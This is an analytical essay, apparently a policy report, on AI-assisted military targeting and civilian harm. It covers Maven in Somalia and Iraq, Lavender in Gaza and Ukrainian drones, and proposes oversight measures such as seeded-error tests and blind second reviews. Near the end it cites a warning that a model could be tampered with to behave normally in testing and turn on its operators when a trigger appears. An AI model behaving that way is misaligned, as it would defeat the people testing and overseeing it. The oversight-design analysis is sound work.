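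Replacing Palantir would be a harder test, and working without any such platform would be harder still. An army could test whether it can work without one by switching Maven off for a week during an exercise. It could count how many targets the staff still developed to the usual standard of evidence, and repeat the exercise each year to see whether that number fell. A headquarters would still have a real choice about using the platform if it could keep fighting at a slower pace, but not if it could only stop or strike with less checking, whatever its contracts allowed.

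### Why Ukrainian drone makers keep an operator

Ukraine is under more pressure to automate than the United States, because it is fighting a larger army on its own territory. Yet every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of one of these companies, Aero Center, gave the practical reason that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. He also said that the operator's command protects civilians.

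The risk of mistaken identity is another reason to keep a human confirming targets. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee describes a case in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. The interviewee calls human confirmation a safety measure more than an ethical one. A system's confidence ratings can also be unreliable. Livingstone reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time while rating its confidence at 90 per cent.

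These drones are weapons, not decision-support systems, but their makers face the same question about the last step. The companies say that people currently do the work better, which fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that institutions keep people as long as this is true. Crews who earn points for confirmed hits have a further reason to prefer whatever finds more targets. Matviyuk wants to use "the human element less and less" and already considers autonomous targeting effective against uncamouflaged targets in large offensives.

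Practice at the front also varies more than the makers' statements suggest. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. But some drones on both sides now complete the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. A person may have chosen the target but can then no longer call off the strike if a civilian walks into view.

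Russia's use of autonomous targeting adds to the pressure. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these are the first civilian deaths from such an attack that Ukraine has documented. Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

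The makers have so far given up little by committing to a human decision, because operators also hit more targets than software does. If software becomes better than operators at finding camouflaged vehicles, a company that still kept the operator would be accepting fewer hits to protect civilians or its own side's soldiers. It would have to explain that to crews who could buy a faster drone from someone else.

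## Whether AI or human policy explains the harm

Recorded civilian deaths from US strikes in Somalia more than tripled after Project Maven's computer vision reached the country in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years on either side of that date, using records from Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties. But the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia nine months before the software arrived.

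### Splitting the rise in Somalia

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises Airwars' counts of strikes and deaths and the share of strikes that harmed civilians. The other rows are derived from those figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
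| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 or more |
| Deaths per harmful strike | about 2.7 | under 2.6 | about 0.9 or less |

At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and 19 from the higher toll per strike. That toll rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians, though the strikes that did so killed no more people each than before.

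The increase in civilian harm per strike is uncertain. About nine of the first 64 strikes harmed civilians, compared with at least 31 of the next 153. Even if the risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. A single incident can also change the result. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* describes an attack on 6 December 2017, the month Maven arrived, that killed five civilians in the hamlet of Illimey, according to Amnesty International. If Airwars counted those deaths in the later period but nobody had yet switched the software on, moving them to the earlier period would cut the rise in deaths per strike from 32 per cent to about 5 per cent. If Airwars counted them in the earlier period but the software was already on, moving them to the later period would increase the rise to about 72 per cent.

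Airwars also counts strikes that the United States has not confirmed. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) argues that Airwars can therefore attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, and warns against using the totals to compare periods. Its examples come from 2023, when Turkish drones were also active and Airwars recorded more alleged than declared US strikes for the first time in over a decade. The problem was probably smaller in 2015–2019.

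Official casualty counts are a poor substitute. By mid-2020, US Africa Command had admitted killing a total of four civilians in its strikes in Somalia. Researchers found that it had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya without interviewing any civilian witnesses. According to The Intercept (2020), the command's files listed seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019.

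### The rules changed first

In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Afterwards, commanders could order strikes without asking the White House. The military also moved approval further down the chain of command and used private contractors more.

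Two generals described the effect of the change differently. Thomas Waldhauser, then head of Africa Command, said in April 2017 that he would keep the requirement of near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations forces in Africa until that June, said the change lowered the burden of proof for who could be targeted. Both could be right, but a lower burden of proof would undermine the rule Waldhauser kept, because that rule protects only people whom staff recognise as civilians. Staff who need less evidence to call a man a fighter will mistake more civilians for fighters.

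The timing suggests that Maven did not cause the surge in strikes. The surge began in July 2017, five months before the software arrived, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. By 19 December the Bureau had counted 32 strikes that year, 30 of them since the start of July, or more than five a month. The War Horse reports at least 48 strikes in 2018 and 61 in 2019, or four and five a month. The 153 strikes in Shabibi's comparison give a higher monthly rate, probably because they include unconfirmed strikes.

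The new rules may not be the whole cause either, since strikes in Somalia didn't increase for three months after the declaration. In Yemen, where Trump made the same change, strikes increased sooner. US forces carried out 30 strikes there within a month of the first reports of the change, nearly as many as in all of 2016, and the annual total tripled before Maven reached Somalia, Iraq or Syria.

Evidence from later years also suggests that human policy explains the harm. ProPublica's *The US Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* reports that strikes in Somalia rose about sixfold after Trump returned to office. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the total number of strikes there so far in 2026.

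| Period | US strikes in Somalia | President | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 19 | Obama | The War Horse |
| 2017 | at least 38 | Trump from 20 January | The War Horse |
| 2018 | at least 48 | Trump | The War Horse |
| 2019 | 61 | Trump | The War Horse |
| 2022 | 13 | Biden | New America |
| 2023 | 15 | Biden | New America |
| 2024 | 21 | Biden | ProPublica |
| First year of Trump's second term | at least 125 | Trump | ProPublica |
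| 2026, to 3 December | 106 | Trump | DeCamp |

These counts come from different trackers, but the swings are too large to be explained by differences between trackers. While Maven spread through the US military, strikes in Somalia fell to about a third of their 2019 level or less, and they jumped when a president who wanted more strikes took office. Most of the increase in deaths after 2017 came from a rise in the number of strikes, so policy probably explains most of that increase.

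Maven's effect on the safety of each strike is harder to determine. Airwars recorded a rise of roughly a third in deaths per strike. This could have happened because looser rules doubled deaths per strike and the software cut them by a third, or because the rules made no difference and the software made strikes a third more deadly. Maven may also have had little effect of any kind at first, since its first users in Somalia disconnected it. Lawfare reports that it reached more than 60 sites worldwide in 2018 but that many potential users remained reluctant.

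Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures can't show which is right, but there was little reason to expect a large benefit from Maven's early versions, because their detection accuracy fell below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent. A review in Inside Story of Katrina Manson's history of the project concludes that Maven's founders mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and gave little attention to civilian casualties. Mistakes in Somalia also had less serious consequences for the military. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

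### Which strikes used AI

The next step would be to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, but the number that used it is classified. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Even in a single case, it can be hard to establish whether AI contributed to the harm. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigates the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in February 2024 when a US strike in Iraq hit a parked car a few metres from him. The strike was one of a wave on more than 85 targets. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven had helped identify the targets. The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. A spokesperson first said there was "no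 indication" that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

The second answer is hard to reconcile with Manson's account that Maven tags every piece of data. The command may be unwilling to look, or the tags may never reach the file on the strike. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's casualty assessments and says the military did not examine the technology used to choose the targets. A military that doesn't record when it uses software to choose targets can't learn whether the software leads to more or fewer civilian deaths, even if its commanders want to know.

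### The van near Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, two farm workers were driving their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat home from an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi's account of Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed the two friends and blew off Barakat's right hand.

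The detection of a vehicle on the road was correct, but people made the disputed judgment that its occupants were enemies. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* reports that a military review found "hostile intent" because the men had not heeded warning shots. But documents that NPR obtained through a lawsuit, described by Michigan Public, show that the troops fired those shots seconds before the airstrikes, leaving the driver almost no time to react. The Pentagon later reopened the case, as NPR (2024) reported, but never released the result.

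If Manson's account is right, both the software and the commander were necessary causes. The troops might never have noticed the van without the detection, and the men might have got home if the commander had been more patient. Better detection can increase the number of mistakes even if human judgment stays the same. If a unit wrongly treats one in 20 of the vehicles it notices as hostile, software that doubles the number it notices also doubles the number of wrong attacks. The rate at which people override the software would not reveal this problem, because nobody had a reason to reject the detection.

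### Cuts to civilian protection before the Iran war

For the Iran war, the policy explanation starts with the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which the Pentagon set up in 2022. Its staff of about 200 mapped where civilians lived and moved, updated the list of sites that forces must not strike, and sometimes argued against proposed strikes.

ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes how the programme ended. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the commanders whether to cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep a small office in Washington or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the first option, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its posts and warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth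 overruled them. By the start of the war about two dozen people remained, some of them part-time. Central Command had one person, although it had said it needed at least nine. According to ProPublica's earlier article, the original team had ten people, and the command refilled a handful of posts for the campaign.

The same article reports that Trump and his aides let lower-level officers authorise lethal force and widened the categories of people they may target. The Intercept (2025) describes similar changes for airstrikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. These changes would speed up strikes with or without AI. They also make software that nominates targets quickly more useful, because more officers can approve the targets.

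The cuts fit the theory of gradual disempowerment badly, because a civilian superior made them for political reasons, not because of competition between armed forces. The commanders who had to fight the wars wanted to keep the oversight, and Central Command said it made their forces more lethal. Saving money doesn't explain the cuts either, since civilian protection across all the commands cost an estimated $80 million a year, a small fraction of the latest budget request for Maven and a related system.

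Former staff told ProPublica that the programme could have made a difference in Iran, including at Minab, because they would have begun mapping the civilian surroundings months before the campaign. Their view deserves weight but also some caution, because they are defending work they lost. The programme had also existed for more than two years without anyone correcting the school's outdated record.

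US strikes had already caused large-scale harm before the Iran war. In the spring of 2025, US forces struck more than 1,000 Houthi targets in Yemen in seven weeks. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon has accepted that a strike on a port killed 80 civilians and one on a detention centre killed 68. The programme was already collapsing when these strikes took place, but they account for nearly all the deaths the Pentagon accepts, so the total is weak evidence of how the cuts affected the average strike.

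Policy can also create work for AI to take over. After the Minab strike, the military gave Maven part of the job of working out whether a building is civilian. But in April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed reviving the protection programme with 70 full-time staff, which would return some of that work to people. The commanders endorsed the idea.

### The civilian deaths that Israeli commanders permitted

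In Gaza, commanders decided how many civilians a strike could put at risk. Kingsley reported in The New York Times that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars, officers often could not approve a strike if they expected any civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. Abraham's sources described a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant and, in some cases, more than 100 for a strike on a senior commander.

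People set these numbers, not software. Lavender's list would have led to far fewer attacks on family homes if the limit on expected civilian deaths had been zero. An officer who approved a strike expected to kill 15 neighbours was following the policy, no matter how carefully they had checked the name. Longer reviews would have spared people Lavender had marked by mistake, but not the neighbours of correctly identified fighters.

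But the harm a limit allows also depends on the number of targets. If a force may kill up to 20 civilians per target, it may kill up to 1,000 in attacks on 50 senior militants and up to 100,000 in attacks on 5,000 junior ones. These are maximums, since many strikes would endanger fewer people or never take place. Lavender and the tracking software made it possible to apply a high limit for junior fighters thousands of times. That limit would have had little effect if staff had needed days to find each fighter.

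Commanders knew that the lists were long when they applied these limits, so the software's contribution doesn't reduce their responsibility. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a force which deliberately shortens verification can't use lack of time to excuse missing precautions.

### Mistaken strikes without AI

US forces made many similar mistakes before they had Maven. In October 2015, an American gunship fired for more than an hour on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. A military investigation concluded that human and systems errors led the strike team to mistake the hospital for a Taliban target. In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. Officials had said the targeted vehicle was full of explosives. Crootof attributes both mistakes to confirmation bias, the tendency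 to read unclear evidence as support for existing beliefs. Parts of the US military had access to AI by 2021, but neither account includes it among the causes.

Pentagon files suggest that such errors were common. Khan (2021) analysed 1,311 confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria for The New York Times. The assessments cover strikes from September 2014 to January 2018, so nearly all of the strikes took place before Maven arrived there. In July 2016, special operations forces bombed what they took for Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, in Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters, but they had killed more than 120 villagers. In Ramadi, analysts mistook a child for an "unknown heavy object" that a man was dragging into a fighting position, and the child died in the strike.

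Some of these strikes followed only seconds of video. The military accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports as credible, but none of the files contains a finding of wrongdoing. Even without AI, then, people can formally approve strikes after a brief look at weak evidence, so the 20-second checks in Gaza don't by themselves show that software caused the haste.

The files cannot show whether mistakes became more or less common with AI, because they cover only strikes that someone reported. A list of well-known disasters has the same limitation. Crootof cites research, covering more than 2,000 incidents, that found misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. AI that reduced misidentification could therefore save many lives.

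Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who studied the casualty files, told Khan about a pattern that predates AI. When the military developed more precise weapons, he said, it used them for attacks in places it would previously have avoided, such as city streets, rather than to "buy down risk for civilians". Commanders could likewise use the time that targeting software saves for additional attacks rather than for protecting civilians.

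### Separating the explanations

Somalia offers the clearest evidence of deliberate human choice. The number of strikes there rose and fell with presidential policy, and a basic sign that people control an institution is that its behaviour changes when they change the rules. Hegseth's cuts and the Israeli limits on civilian deaths are also decisions by identifiable people, who could reverse them. Any influence that analysts and lawyers lost in these cases went to their superiors.

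The evidence for disempowerment is narrower. Staff at Central Command reportedly trusted Maven too much before the Minab strike and expected it to catch old data. If the command really can't tell whether AI helped choose a target, its leaders have lost some ability to supervise their own forces. But officials might also claim not to know in order to avoid the question.

The strike near Barisha and the bombing of junior militants in Gaza fit both explanations. People set the policy, and software gave them more opportunities to apply it. When two causes multiply each other's effects, dividing the harm between them can be misleading, as this made-up example of civilian deaths per month shows.

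| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 2 | 2 |
| Loose rules | 4 | 12 |

In this case, introducing AI under strict rules adds no deaths, loosening the rules without AI adds two, and doing both adds ten. A government could prevent most of those ten deaths by restoring the strict rules or by removing the AI, so showing that policy was a cause would not rule out AI as another cause.

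Somalia provides evidence for three of the four combinations of strict or loose rules with or without Maven. The military operated under strict rules without Maven until March 2017, loose rules without it for the rest of that year, and loose rules with it in 2018 and 2019. Shabibi's comparison combines the first two periods, so a fairer test of Maven would start in July 2017, when the surge began under the loose rules. The Biden years might provide evidence for the fourth combination, strict rules with Maven, if the military disclosed whether its forces in Somalia were using Maven and what rules they followed.

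A proper comparison needs a record of each strike that shows whether software or a person first identified the target, which rules applied, who approved the strike and what outside investigators later found. The comparison should also include targets that staff decided not to attack, since safer software might reduce harm by preventing some strikes. Because Maven reached different sites at different times, researchers could compare the change in civilian deaths at sites that had just received it with the change at sites still waiting for it, provided both followed the same rules.

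Responsible Statecraft proposes that reviews after strikes be required to disclose the algorithms' role, and that independent investigators have a right of access modelled on aviation rules. The United States is instead disclosing less about Somalia, where Africa Command stopped publishing its estimates of casualties and possible civilian harm in 2025.

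## How the indicators could be measured

Nearly every warning sign in AI-assisted targeting has a possible innocent explanation. Reviews may get shorter because analysts did more work earlier, and rejections may become rarer because the software improved. Finding out whether the innocent explanation is right takes several measurements with different weaknesses. The table lists nine, and a headquarters should break each one down by type of target wherever it can.

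| Indicator | Definition | Data source | Direction of concern | Main false alarm | Main way of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Median working time a person spends on one nomination | Software logs | Falling | Analysts did more of the checking earlier | Leaving the file open |
| Errors caught in seeded tests | Share of planted wrong nominations that reviewers reject | Exercises | Falling | Harder planted errors | Warning the reviewers |
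| Override rate | Share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change | Decision logs | Falling | More accurate software | Rejecting a token share |
| Quota pressure | Extra approvals of similar files when a unit is behind its expected total | Times of decisions | Rising | Real deadlines, such as an aircraft's departure | Spreading hasty approvals over the day |
| Age of evidence | Share of approved targets whose newest confirmation is older than a set limit | Target files | Rising | Old sites that rarely change | Renewing the date without looking again |
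| Independent checks | Share of approved targets checked against a source that could have exposed an error | Audits of target files | Falling | More remote sites with no second source | Counting the same data twice |
| Staff per nomination | People who examine evidence, per 100 nominations a day | Duty rosters | Falling | Software took over clerical work | Counting people who review nothing |
| Performance without the system | Share of test files that staff judge correctly with the software off | Regular tests | Falling | An intake of new recruits | Sending only the best analysts |
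| Time needed to withdraw the system | Days until a unit can work without it at an agreed pace and standard of evidence | Yearly exercise | Rising | A harder scenario | Preparing targets in advance |

A headquarters can measure six of these indicators throughout the year from logs, target files and rosters. The seeded-error test, the test without the software and the withdrawal exercise take staff away from other work, so a headquarters would run them once a quarter or once a year. Inspectors can use the six routine measurements to decide where to run the other three.

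### One set of figures, two explanations

Suppose a headquarters reviews 1,000 nominations a quarter. Over a year, its review time per nomination falls from 12 minutes to four, and its override rate falls from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. Two histories could produce those figures. In both, reviewers reject no correct nominations.

| Quarter | Review time | Override rate | Software improved: errors caught | Software improved: wrong targets approved | Reviewers stopped looking: errors caught | Reviewers stopped looking: wrong targets approved |
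|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes | 8% | 80% | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| 2 | 9 minutes | 6% | 80% | 15 | 60% | 40 |
| 3 | 6 minutes | 4% | 80% | 10 | 40% | 60 |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 2% | 80% | 5 | 20% | 80 |

If the software improved, its accuracy rose from 90 to 97.5 per cent and reviewers kept catching four out of five errors. If the reviewers gradually stopped checking, accuracy stayed at 90 per cent and they missed more errors each quarter. By the end of the year, the headquarters is approving five wrong targets a quarter in the first case and 80 in the second, and no one can tell from the two figures it reports which case applies.

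A seeded-error test can distinguish the two histories. If 50 errors were planted in the fourth quarter, reviewers would catch about 40 in the first history and about ten in the second. A blind second review would provide separate evidence. A team from outside the unit would take 200 approved files, remove the software's recommendation and re-examine the targets using other sources. If the team caught every mistake, it would find about one wrong target in the first history and 16 in the second.

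If reviewers catch most planted errors but the outside team still finds many wrong targets, the real errors are probably of a kind that the files don't show. Inspectors should then look at the age of the evidence and the share of independent checks.

The test without the software helps commanders choose a remedy. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors with the software on but judge files as well as before with it off, they still have the skill but have stopped using it. A commander can respond by shortening the target list or giving reviewers more time. If both scores have fallen, the reviewers need retraining.

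Both explanations can be partly true. If accuracy rose to 95 per cent and the share of errors that reviewers caught fell to 40 per cent, the override rate would again be 2 per cent. The headquarters would approve 30 wrong targets in the fourth quarter, up from 20 in the first, even though its software made half as many mistakes.

### Planting errors safely

A planted error must never lead to a strike, so the safest arrangement is an exercise on a copy of the targeting software with no link to weapons or live databases. The organisers could replay data from a past campaign and insert files containing deliberate errors, along with some they know to be correct. Invented data would reveal fewer secrets, but reviewers might recognise it and check more carefully than usual.

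Someone outside the unit should keep the list of planted files. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when or how many errors to expect. Afterwards, the organisers would explain each missed error to the reviewer. They would also delete the planted files, because a false entry that leaked into the real database could stay there for years, as the old label on the Minab school did.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes that have killed people. Just Security describes strikes in Kabul in 2021 and near the Lebanese border in 2023 whose victims had been handling water jugs. A test could label a family loading jugs into a car as fighters loading explosives. It could also include a former barracks that is now a clinic.

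Testing during real operations would show how reviewers behave when their decisions have consequences. But a single failure of the safeguard that stops test files from reaching a weapon could kill someone. The blind second review avoids this danger because it uses decisions people have already made.

### Lessons from airports and breast screening

Airports test screeners while they work. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Once the screener has responded or failed to, the software reveals the test and records the result. A wrong answer on one of these tests delays a passenger at worst.

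Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A seeded-error test in which half the files are wrong would therefore make reviewers look better than they are. For software that is 97.5 per cent accurate, a realistic test with 50 planted errors would need 2,000 files. At four minutes a file, 20 reviewers would each need nearly seven hours.

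Projected images test only whether a screener recognises a threat on the screen, while covert tests cover the whole checkpoint. ABC News reported in 2015 that US investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past security in 67 of 70 attempts. The closest equivalent in targeting is planting an outdated entry in a copy of a database, an error that anyone from the first analyst to the commander might catch.

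Britain's breast-screening programme has specialists read sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes and compare their scores with their colleagues'. But test scores can understate how well people do their jobs. In 2008, David Gur and colleagues found that nine radiologists did better in the clinic than in a laboratory test. A headquarters should therefore pay more attention to changes in scores across similar tests than to any one score.

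Screening programmes also find out about some of their real mistakes, because women whose cancer the readers missed may be diagnosed before their next appointment. A headquarters rarely hears afterwards that it wrongly approved a target. To find its mistakes, it would have to investigate reports of civilian deaths and a random sample of strikes that nobody had complained about.

### Thresholds and small samples

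There is no accepted minimum for how many errors a targeting reviewer should catch. Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a related standard in a bill under which AI-enabled systems that use force could not have higher error rates than trained human operators (Just Security, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026).

That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't account for volume. At the same error rate, a longer list contains more mistakes, so a headquarters should also limit the total number of wrong targets it expects to approve. Staying within that limit would mean reviewing targets more carefully as the list grows.

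Tests with few planted errors can easily mislead. If reviewers catch eight of ten, their true catch rate could be from about 44 to 97 per cent. If they catch two of ten, it could be from about 3 to 56 per cent. These ranges overlap, so ten errors may not be enough to distinguish the two histories in the example. If reviewers catch the same proportions of 50 planted errors, the ranges narrow to about 66 to 90 per cent and 10 to 34 per cent. A small unit could combine several quarters' results, but it would then be slower to notice a recent decline.

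Collecting many indicators also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the nine has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given quarter, and the chances are independent, at least one will do so in 37 per cent of quarters. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look. If it automatically blocked a commander's promotion, commanders would put their effort into avoiding alarms.

### Reviewers who learn the test

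If a headquarters requires reviews to last ten minutes, some reviewers will open a file and do something else until the time is up. The logs might show a suspicious number of reviews ending just after ten minutes. A record of which sources the reviewer opened is harder to fake, but people can click through images without looking at them. An inspector could instead stop reviewers after randomly chosen decisions and ask what evidence would have changed their minds.

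A minimum override rate would encourage token rejections. Reviewers who have to reject 5 per cent of files could reject every twentieth one. A test that includes correct files would expose them, because they would reject two or three of 50 wrong files and about as many of 50 correct ones. A shrewder reviewer would reject the lowest-ranked targets, which the force was unlikely to strike anyway, so some of the planted errors should be near the top of the list.

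For these reasons, a headquarters shouldn't set targets for review time or override rate. Both are more useful as signs of where to test.

Commanders can game the tests too, by choosing a quiet week or putting their best analysts on shift. Inspectors can prevent this by picking the dates and shifts at random. The software may also behave differently in an exercise, which is a harder problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an adversary could tamper with a model so that it works normally in testing and turns against its operators only when a trigger appears. A blind second review of real targets might detect the damage, but a test of the reviewers would not.

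### Who could collect the data

Commanders already control the logs and know why a week was unusual. But they are also accountable for the number of targets struck, so someone else should run the tests and keep the original results.

Inspectors general, the Pentagon's internal watchdogs, can read secret files and report findings that embarrass their superiors, but they usually can't order commanders to fix the problems they find. In May 2026, one reported that the Pentagon had begun shutting down its legally required programme to reduce civilian harm (Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026)). By then most of the programme's staff had gone.

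Other offices that might help are short of staff or could lose funding. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check how AI systems perform in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

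Legislatures can require measurements and withhold money if they don't receive them, but first they need to know what to ask for. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* describes how little the House committee's leaders knew about AI's role in the strikes on Iran. Rob Wittman, a member of the committee, said he was confident that a human was in the loop. A person is probably involved in every case, but lawmakers also need to know how many wrong targets that person stops.

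Allies have a direct interest in these measurements, since they may share intelligence with a headquarters or take part in its strikes. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so American and NATO staff could review the same planted files and compare results. But an ally that depends on American intelligence may be reluctant to insist on such a comparison.

Outside researchers are free to publish unwelcome results. They have already tested cadets and soldiers in experiments, and they could design the planted errors and analyse anonymised scores. But without security clearance, they can't see the files behind real strikes.

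### The gap in Directive 3000.09

Whoever collects the figures needs the authority to demand them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) leaves out decision support because software that proposes a target is not a weapon. Such software does not appear even in the directive's list of exclusions, quoted by GlobalSpec, which covers cyber operations, unarmed drones and mines.

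In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The order also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year and make sure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). These requirements wouldn't by themselves extend the directive to decision support. In a letter about the directive, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon about harm to service members from both AI targeting recommendations and weapons.

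The House version of the annual defence bill would close the gap by making the Pentagon extend its policy to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He says the many specialists in a conventional planning staff check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reaches a decision.

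Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general quoted in the same article, supports oversight but fears that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. Rules tied to measured performance could reduce that problem. If reviewers and software together approved fewer wrong targets, the rules could let the force handle a longer list without a new law.

The Senate version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require a repository of failures and near misses, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and training in how to question and override AI outputs. If a reviewer catches a wrong target, staff may not report it, because the procedure worked. The repository should count these catches, since they are the best direct evidence that review changes outcomes.

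Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton have proposed a separate bill that would have the Pentagon study how AI affects its staff's skills. That study could produce the test without the software. But according to Just Security, the Senate bills don't specify how much time, information and independence reviewers need, and few of them require reports of over-reliance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and that a named person be accountable for each engagement. Checking whether those reviews were careful would require something like a seeded-error test.

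The two chambers must agree on a single text, which usually passes in December or January. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards.

### The Washington hearing and the Geneva talks

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing appears to be the one recorded in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't pass legislation.

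The hearing's five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so they could raise concerns about human control but were unlikely to provide figures on it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Lawmakers could also ask whether reviewers have been tested with planted errors and, if so, what share they caught in the last test.

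The international talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva don't cover decision support. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, notes that they have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons since 2013. A working definition from November 2024 covers systems that identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". Lavender and Maven recommend targets for people to approve, so rules based on that definition would not cover them.

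A lawyer might argue that approving targets without looking at them doesn't count as intervention. A seeded-error test in which reviewers caught almost none of the errors would be good evidence for that argument. The United Nations also has a broader process, which began with a General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024, but such resolutions don't bind states.

### The case for secrecy

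Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of these figures secret. An enemy who learned that reviewers miss a certain kind of decoy would build more decoys of that kind, and one who knew the age limit for evidence could guess which sites the force would have to check again. Publishing each unit's results could reveal where it is fighting. Reviewers might also stop admitting mistakes if every admission could be reported in the press or used in court.

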